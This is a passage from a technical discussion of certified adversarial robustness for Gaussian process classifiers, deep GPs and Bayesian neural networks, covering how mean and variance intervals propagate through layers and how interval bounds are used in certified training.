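The preprint of *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* suggested that extending its bounds to DGPs might be "surprisingly straightforward". The published version says only that it may be possible. The extension would bound how far each layer's output can move and pass that bound to the next layer. DGPs usually have few hidden units, which would keep the calculation manageable.

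But a bound that ignores variance is no longer safe in a DGP. In the earlier worked example, raising the variance of the hidden value from 0 to 1 while keeping its mean fixed lowered the output mean from 1 to 0.71. An attacker can therefore change a later layer's mean by changing an earlier layer's variance. The variance bounds of Patanè and colleagues could in principle account for this effect. One would compute intervals for the mean and variance of each hidden unit, then carry them through the moment-matching formulas. The intervals would widen from layer to layer, and with three or more layers the proof would cover only the moment-matched approximation of the DGP.

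### Certified training of Bayesian neural networks

Guarantees for BNNs must account for uncertain weights as well as altered inputs. Blaas and colleagues describe an earlier method that solves a separate nonlinear optimisation problem for every network sampled from the posterior and gives only a statistical guarantee. A GP avoids this because its mean and variance average over all functions in the posterior.

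Certified training uses a bound during learning, not only on the finished model. PGD may miss the worst perturbation and so overestimate the adversarial objective J. Certified training replaces the result of the attack with a proven lower bound on the likelihood over the whole region, and maximises that.

For a BNN, one can draw a set of weights and pass intervals through the network. If each coordinate of a layer's input lies within r of a centre c, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives outputs within |W|r of Wc, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Repeating this for every layer gives an interval for each logit, and training can use the gradient of the resulting bound to tighten it. The same calculation could give a region that contains the features passed to a GP output layer. Training would then directly penalise a large region, which spectral normalisation with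 a constant near 1 does not do.
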